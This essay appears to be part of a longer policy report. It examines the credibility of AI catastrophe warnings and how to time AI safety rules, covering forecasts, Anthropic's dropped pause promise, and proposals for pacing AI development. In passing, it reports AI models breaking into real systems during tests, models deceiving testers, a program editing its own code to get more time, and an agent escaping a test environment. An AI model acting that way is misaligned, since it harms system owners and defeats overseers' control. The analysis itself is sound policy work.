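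Three months later, they were badly surprised by how much AI had sped up progress. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a laboratory's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

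The forecasters have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and the model of August 2026 predicted slower progress. These errors suggest that the forecasters don't always exaggerate, though a sceptic can fairly say that forecasts which change this much in a year aren't worth much. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the low end, much of the surprise would disappear.

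Some people who share the team's worries thought the reaction went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the laboratories were already describing how fast they were moving.

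### The incidents and warnings of 2026

By the time of the November forecast, AI systems had begun to do some of the things people had warned about. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

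Criminals have also misused AI. In October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after preparations that included hijacking one of the exchange's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal thought the other steps had needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026).

In 2023, an AI system breaking into a company on its own was still hypothetical. The break-ins since then don't come close to human extinction, but they suggest that the conditions for a more serious loss of control are developing.

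The warnings also became more specific. In September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate and a November one by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months.

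Scored against events up to December 2026, the main warnings look like this:

| Warning | Type | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Undated | Right but early about misuse |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Undated | No catastrophe, some minor loss of control |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Undated | Cannot be scored |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Dated, 2027 most likely | About 75% of the predicted pace |
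| Coxon, September 2026 | Dated, possible by 2031 | Still open |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Dated, over 10% by 2036 | Still open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Dated and conditional, probable in 2027 without a slowdown | Still open |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Dated, about 20% by November 2027 | Still open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Dated, possible by November 2027 | Still open |

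No catastrophe forecast in this table has passed its date, so on a strict count there are no false alarms about catastrophe yet. This is only a limited defence of the warnings, because the earlier ones gave no dates and the dated ones are new.

Several of the new warnings can be tested soon. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Shlegeris is right and that there is no such risk. If the year passes quietly, the listener's belief in Shlegeris should fall only to 44%. Lifland and colleagues could lose more credibility, since they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't arrive and nobody has slowed AI development, a listener who began equally divided between their forecast and the view that this was impossible should lower their belief in the forecast to between 26% and 39%. If governments or companies do slow development, the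 forecast no longer applies and the preparedness paradox does.

Wennerberg thinks people who warn about AI risk also have a credibility problem that has nothing to do with getting dates wrong. They discuss human extinction in a calm, technical tone and then go back to work, sometimes at the companies building the technology. Most people who believed in a 10% chance of extinction next year would be frantic, so outsiders suspect that the researchers don't mean it. Coxon's decision to give up his job was at least some evidence that he meant it.

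### Looking for failed predictions

Accusations of crying wolf were already common before the warnings that gave specific dates. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

In January 2025 a writer who supports the AI safety movement looked for AI risk predictions that had failed. The writer checked five examples of the accusation, including Roose's, and none cited a specific failed prediction. An appeal on Twitter for dated predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false also produced no qualifying examples. Hinton, a frequent target, had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043.

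The search found some exaggeration. In a 2023 report, a policy group classed models above a certain size as able to threaten humanity if they were built badly, though developers had already released some that large without serious trouble. Someone also alleged that the protest group Stop AI had once claimed that any model above that size risked extinction, but the author couldn't confirm this.

This audit was very limited. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, many of them already sympathetic to the author, and searching Twitter replies can't show that no failed predictions exist. The standard also excluded much of what annoys critics, such as demands for emergency laws for models that turn out to be harmless. These demands are a kind of false alarm even if they don't predict a date. The author counted them as mistakes that help create a cry-wolf effect, but not as failed predictions.

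Still, unlike most people who issue warnings, the author named a condition for admitting defeat. The author wrote that if AI capable of overpowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

Some critics argue more broadly that people have always panicked about new technology. The investor Sarah Guo said at the same conference that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. The audit looked for examples of this and found only smaller fears, such as Victorian doctors' worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly said the collider was safe, whereas AI researchers have given no such reassurance about AI.

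Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because many experts were frightened of them. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that alarm about them has recurred for decades and has mostly been wrong. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said nuclear war was certain within ten years unless countries restricted their weapons. The decades since show that Snow was far too confident, but they are much weaker evidence against moderate warnings. If the risk had been 1% a year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1960 to 2026.

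Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a narrower criticism that fits the evidence better. He accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of the risks are real, but he rejects Coxon's five-year scenario and thinks the constant attention to extinction has made things worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people in the AI industry, promises as well as warnings, have been wrong. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, recalls Bill Gates saying in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. People who overestimate what their technology will do might well overestimate its dangers too.

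### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses his name for a general problem. The most easily alarmed people are the first to raise each concern about AI, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others rightly dismiss the concern, but they keep dismissing it out of habit after the technology improves, because they have learned that only cranks take it seriously.

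According to the supplement, people also dismissed several other warning signs. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering viruses and stealing nuclear codes, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived their testers, and a research program tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. All these systems were too weak to do much damage. The argument is that researchers and officials will be used to such stories by the time a system is strong enough.

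In the ordinary cry-wolf effect, a false alarm about a tornado reduces trust in the forecaster, but Lemoine's alarm may have discredited the whole subject, so that a more careful person who raises it later is also trusted less. The subject could also lose credibility without a failed prediction, if people get used to small incidents.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few anecdotes. The break-ins of 2026 are a partial test, because AI systems had misbehaved in milder ways for years, and this time institutions responded. After further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally. So the earlier dismissals didn't prevent action, but they may have delayed it, since it came only after break-ins at real companies.

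A better test would compare subjects that had an embarrassing early alarm, such as AI sentience, with subjects that didn't, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Do AI companies profit from fear?

Academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, and the charge has since become much more common. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Jones calls this "criti-hype" and says that people who hear of a new catastrophe can't tell whether it is real or a company is about to sell shares. He also suspects companies of wanting rules that would raise their rivals' costs.

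Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

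This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and didn't start as marketing. But companies may still gain from sincere warnings, and people may still suspect bias, which can make even an honest employee less credible, as in Morris's model. People with nothing to sell are therefore better placed to give these warnings, though they usually know less about the newest systems.

### "Too successful too soon"

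In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies threats to humanity, worried that that spring's publicity about AI risk had been "too successful too soon". He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing like extinction. The scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look silly, and critics who had concentrated on everyday harms would seem right. The real danger would then be close, but the people warning of it would have lost the support they needed.

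He didn't think the outreach had been a mistake. He wanted advocates to say clearly that nobody knew the date, to cooperate with researchers on everyday harms, and to remember that they might lose the public argument again within five years.

The main reply was that AI would keep improving visibly even if the worst dangers were decades away. People in 2033 would see far more impressive systems and expect further progress, so hardly anyone would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter was less hopeful and expected people to enjoy useful, apparently harmless AI and conclude that the "doomers" had nearly spoiled it.

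Both sides were partly right about the next three years. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By February 2025 the mood among politicians had changed, and US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". This was close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared, but three years sooner. In May, however, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, and by late 2026 his government was asking AI companies for outside audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

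Company leaders have also become more worried, or at least more willing to say so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The heads of rival companies would be unlikely to repeat the warnings of 2023 in stronger terms if those warnings had discredited the subject. But Altman and Hassabis had already signed the extinction statement, so their support shows that people who gave the earlier warnings still hold their views, not that they convinced anyone new.

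### What polls and elections can show

Public concern didn't collapse either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. A strong cry-wolf effect should have reduced that share after August 2023, as companies kept releasing models without a disaster. But the question also covers jobs, privacy and other concerns about AI, so belief in extinction risk could have fallen without changing the total.

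Support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. Jones cites a figure of 89% from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, while arguing that the extinction story is mostly hype. Someone can want strict rules for AI because of copyright theft or biased decisions without fearing that it will kill them.

AI first became a real campaign issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, but AI seems to have decided few races. These results are encouraging for people who want AI laws, but they give little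 indication of whether voters believe the warnings of catastrophe.

These measures can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of events. Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI released GPT-4, and both of 2023's famous statements appeared. Any of these could explain the 14-point rise in concern. In 2026 the break-ins, the faster progress and the alarming forecasts also came within months of one another, and the progress helped cause the forecasts. Even unchanged concern is hard to interpret, because failed warnings might have lowered it while better AI raised it.

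Researchers could isolate part of the effect experimentally by showing a random half of a sample the old headlines about GPT-2 or *AI 2027*, then asking everyone how much they trust a new warning about AI. They could also start tracking a group of people now, record who has heard that AI might take over research in 2027, and see whose trust falls if 2028 begins without that happening.

That would also test Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument properly. He imagined a world where dangerous AI is still far off in 2028, but AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. So far the reply has held up better, because visible progress revived the concern after the lull of 2025. But the movement has more to lose in 2028 than it did in 2023, because its best-known statements in 2023 gave no date and several of its leading figures have now named the next twelve months.

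## Timing AI safety warnings and rules

People who want rules for AI have to decide when to ask for them. A warning takes little effort to give, but a rule burdens companies and their customers from the day it takes effect, whether or not the danger ever comes. But if legislators wait for proof of the danger, the technology may be much harder to change.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily steer a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built factories, careers and habits around it. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

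Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could notice quickly and correct easily. By that standard, a rule that lapses after two years is safer than one that only a new treaty can undo.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if AI suddenly becomes much more capable, governments that waited for strong evidence may be unprepared, or even unable to prevent the harm. That last possibility makes the AI dilemma worse than Collingridge's, in which a late rule is expensive but still does some good.

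### Rules based on computing power

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them before release. Most have used the number of computing operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before they start training, and a high threshold exempts small firms because they can't afford that much computing.

The Future Society, a policy group whose 2023 report classed large models as a possible threat to humanity, set one of the lowest training-compute thresholds, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020.

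The same number is easier to defend when it triggers lighter duties. In 2025 the European Commission adopted 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough test of whether a model counts as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. The developer of a model above that line mostly has to keep technical documents and have a copyright policy. Much heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes only above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

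Any fixed threshold gets out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and so avoid the rule. More developers can also afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations over time, so the rule comes to apply to models that are no longer unusual.

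Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the link between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base rules on. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide what the developer had to do based on what they found. If the threshold were somewhat too low, examiners would waste a little time, which does much less harm than banning a harmless model.

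### California's vetoed bill

Commentators describe the threshold in California's bill SB 1047 in different ways, partly because legislators kept changing it. The first version, from February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with any model likely to perform as well as those. That could eventually have included quite cheap models. The version the legislature passed in August covered a new model only if its training both took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million requirement would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

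Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut them down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. They would not have been allowed to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt universities and people who publish their models for anyone to use. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted legislators to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, said it mostly asked large companies to do safety testing they had already promised.

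Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but said that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a rule covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security.

His point about small models was fair, but the bill was not obviously too early. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, and nobody seems to have released a model above the threshold before the veto. The bill would therefore have required little of developers at first and more as their models grew. Less than two years after the veto, AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems.

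In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It also sets its training compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California therefore got the less demanding parts of SB 1047 a year late and still lacks most of the stricter provisions.

### Europe's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and let a human oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. An amendment in July 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus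 on AI Enters Into Force*.

The main official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because the rules were unclear. Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the delay, objecting that it would leave people unprotected from systems that employers and officials were already using.

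Both sides had a point, because the law came after the harm had begun but before the standards were ready. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest. Legislators dropped the condition and kept the dates. The condition would have spared companies from guessing how to comply, but it would also have given opponents of the law a reason to delay the standards.

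The AI Act also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them while the bill was going through. The 2026 amendment did not change the timetable for those models.

### Promises to act if a sign appears

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of a large charitable foundation who now works at Anthropic, has promoted conditional commitments as a way around the dilemma. These are promises made now to act if a stated sign of danger appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model gains capability X, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

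His main example is a model that could guide a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing one, the developer would need refusals that users can't talk the model out of. It would also need strong security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals. Until such a model exists, the developer only has to test its models.

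This lets people speak up early and put off the sacrifices until later. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can sign the same promise as someone who expects it next year, because the sceptic will have to give up almost nothing if the danger is that far off. Signers also don't have to name a date, so they can't be embarrassed by getting it wrong.

But a promise to act on a warning sign works only if people can recognise the sign, it appears early enough for them to respond, and whoever made the promise keeps it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* casts doubt on such promises with a hypothetical one from 2020, to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, without a general pause. The post proposes that companies act as if they had made that promise, and pause.

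One could equally conclude that people in 2020 would have picked the wrong sign for when to stop. The first deceptive models were too weak to do much harm, and stopping there would have kept researchers from studying the more capable models that came next. But a promise to stop means little if developers can always decide, once the sign appears, that it was the wrong one.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

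Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and that California, New York and the EU drew on them for their laws.

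On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. In explaining why, Anthropic (2026) said that the first demanding level had gone well. That level was mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had defined it in detail and switched on the required protections in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

The higher levels had gone badly, partly because Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had reached them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter protections, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking rivals or governments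 to do the same.

A single company also could not achieve some of the protections alone. The research institute RAND had said that securing model weights against the most capable governments' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that by this stage governments would see the danger and help, but they had acted much more slowly than AI had advanced.

Another problem Williams and Freund describe is that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause.

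The promise was never as firm as it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent protections. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many people thought Anthropic had bound itself. Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

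Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by laboratories worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but they came to think that admitting a promise is unrealistic is better than keeping it on paper and using the escape clause later. They also valued the new reports on overall risk, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, though the company would still mostly be judging itself.

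Critics who warned against conditional commitments can fairly point out that Anthropic kept the detailed, manageable part of its promise and withdrew the vague, demanding part before it came due. The new February policy replaced two thresholds for AI that does AI research with a single one, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. METR estimated in November that AI was helping Anthropic progress nearly twice as fast, which is close to that threshold, although the two baselines may differ. The old policy set an earlier threshold, a model that could do the work of a junior researcher, at which Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. The new policy only recommends that the whole industry provide such an explanation.

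OpenAI's experience was somewhat better. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework, and described stronger security and monitoring in response. The threshold led to more protection, but OpenAI has since released Astra models. In September, an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. By the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended that developers have structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of advanced training run.

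### Three proposals from 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Developing the tools would take few resources, and governments would have little reason to regret it if progress turned out to be slow. But the signers didn't say what should prompt governments to use the tools.

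Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and ways to govern the overall pace. He still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

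Amodei's most specific idea is to require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

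The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down a little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, six such waits would gain 84 days.

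Even that overstates the delay, as Häggström says, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. The company can continue its research with its previous model. If the new model would make research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by only about three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same waits delay progress by about 13 and 81 days.

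So the rule slows development only a little while AI is a modest help, and much more once AI does most of the work, which is roughly when slowing it would be most useful. The effect also depends on the length of the wait. If each model could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. A company could also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, since the rule applies only to models that are significantly more capable.

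OpenAI's leaders made the third proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

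They would measure progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Laboratories can at least calculate and compare perplexity scores, which they could not do with Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter, so even people who agree that the world needs a way to slow AI development can disagree about how to measure its progress.

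| Proposal | What it asks for now | What it leaves for later | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government work on tools for slowing down | Any actual slowdown | No sign that would trigger one |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days | Longer waits | Only 14 days until a law passes |
| OpenAI's limits | Agreement on a shared measure and a first limit | Proof of safeguards at each further limit | No first limit and no enforcer |

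All three come from people inside the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition is making AI more dangerous but doesn't think he should set the pace. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and a company in the lead may benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

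### Building resilience or stopping now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base drastic policies on guesses about superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Examples are better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They would stop fraudulent emails mainly with better filters, rather than by trying to build a model that never writes one. They also worry that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure could then affect everybody.

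The pace of change in 2026 counts against their expectation of slow change, at least inside the laboratories, but their advice doesn't depend much on that expectation. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs were worth making without a forecast of whether the next intruder would be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent. The weakness of resilience is that it works only if somebody is left to recover.

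In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows which step in AI development would be fatal, and that humanity wouldn't get a second try. They want an international halt now, enforced through control of the most advanced chips.

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained why he doesn't expect a clear sign. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful because everyone who hears it knows at once that reacting won't look foolish, and that AI has no equivalent. Karnofsky's if-then commitments are in a way an attempt to create one. Anthropic's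 trouble with its biology tests suggests that this is hard, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

Häggström mentions a related debate about whether a company or its employees should stop alone and raise the alarm. Anthropic says that if it stopped, it would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund accept this problem but note that a pause would have been a credible signal of how serious the risks are and might have pushed others to act. Nobody has tried a long pause, so there is no evidence on how rivals would respond.

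### An illustrative ranking of measures

Invented numbers can at least show what these people disagree about. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and governments can choose between three measures. A duty to report dangerous capabilities costs 1 unit, a short delay costs 20 and a long pause costs 300. If any one of them would fully prevent the loss, the cost-loss rule justifies the reporting duty when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, the delay above 2% and the pause above 30%.

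A reporting duty will not reliably prevent a catastrophe. Suppose it prevents only 1% of the expected loss by itself, while the delay prevents 25% and the pause 75%. The reporting duty then saves at most 10 units, so it is worth its cost only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. The threshold for the delay is 8%, so the delay replaces the reporting duty as the easiest measure to justify.

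Lost credibility can reverse the order again. Suppose that if there was never any danger, advocates of a delay lose influence worth 30 units, advocates of a pause lose 200, and advocates of reporting lose almost none. Because these losses occur only when the danger isn't real, the threshold becomes the cost plus the lost influence, divided by the loss prevented plus the lost influence. For the delay, that is 50 divided by 280, or about 18%.

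| Measure | Cost | Threshold if fully effective | Threshold if partly effective | Threshold with lost credibility too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Short delay | 20 | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Long pause | 300 | 30% | 40% | 53% |

The thresholds show only whether a measure is better than doing nothing, not which measure is best. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and credibility is left aside, the reporting duty gains 4 units on average, the pause 75 and the delay 105. The pause becomes the best of the three only when the chance of catastrophe is above 56%.

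The same arithmetic shows why companies don't want to pause alone. Suppose a pause costs one company 60 units but prevents only 5% of a 1,000-unit loss, because its rivals carry on. The pause would save at most 50 units, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain, unless it had a decent chance of persuading the rivals to pause too.

The results also depend heavily on the size of the loss. Someone who puts the loss from human extinction at 100,000 units, and keeps the other assumptions the same, should support a partly effective pause once the risk exceeds 0.4%. People who seem to disagree about probabilities may instead disagree about how large the loss would be.

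The table leaves out the main benefit of a reporting duty, which is what governments learn from the reports. If the chance of a real danger is 10%, and the reports would reveal it in time for a pause to work as well as it would today, governments could wait and pause only if the danger proved real. That would gain 450 units one time in ten, or 44 on average after subtracting the burden of reporting, compared with 5 for a delay now.

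The value of this plan depends on the chance that the sign appears in time and that governments or companies then do what they promised. If that chance is 20%, the plan is worth 8 units instead of 44. Below about 13%, an immediate delay is better. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put the chance near zero, and their view has been harder to dispute since February 2026.
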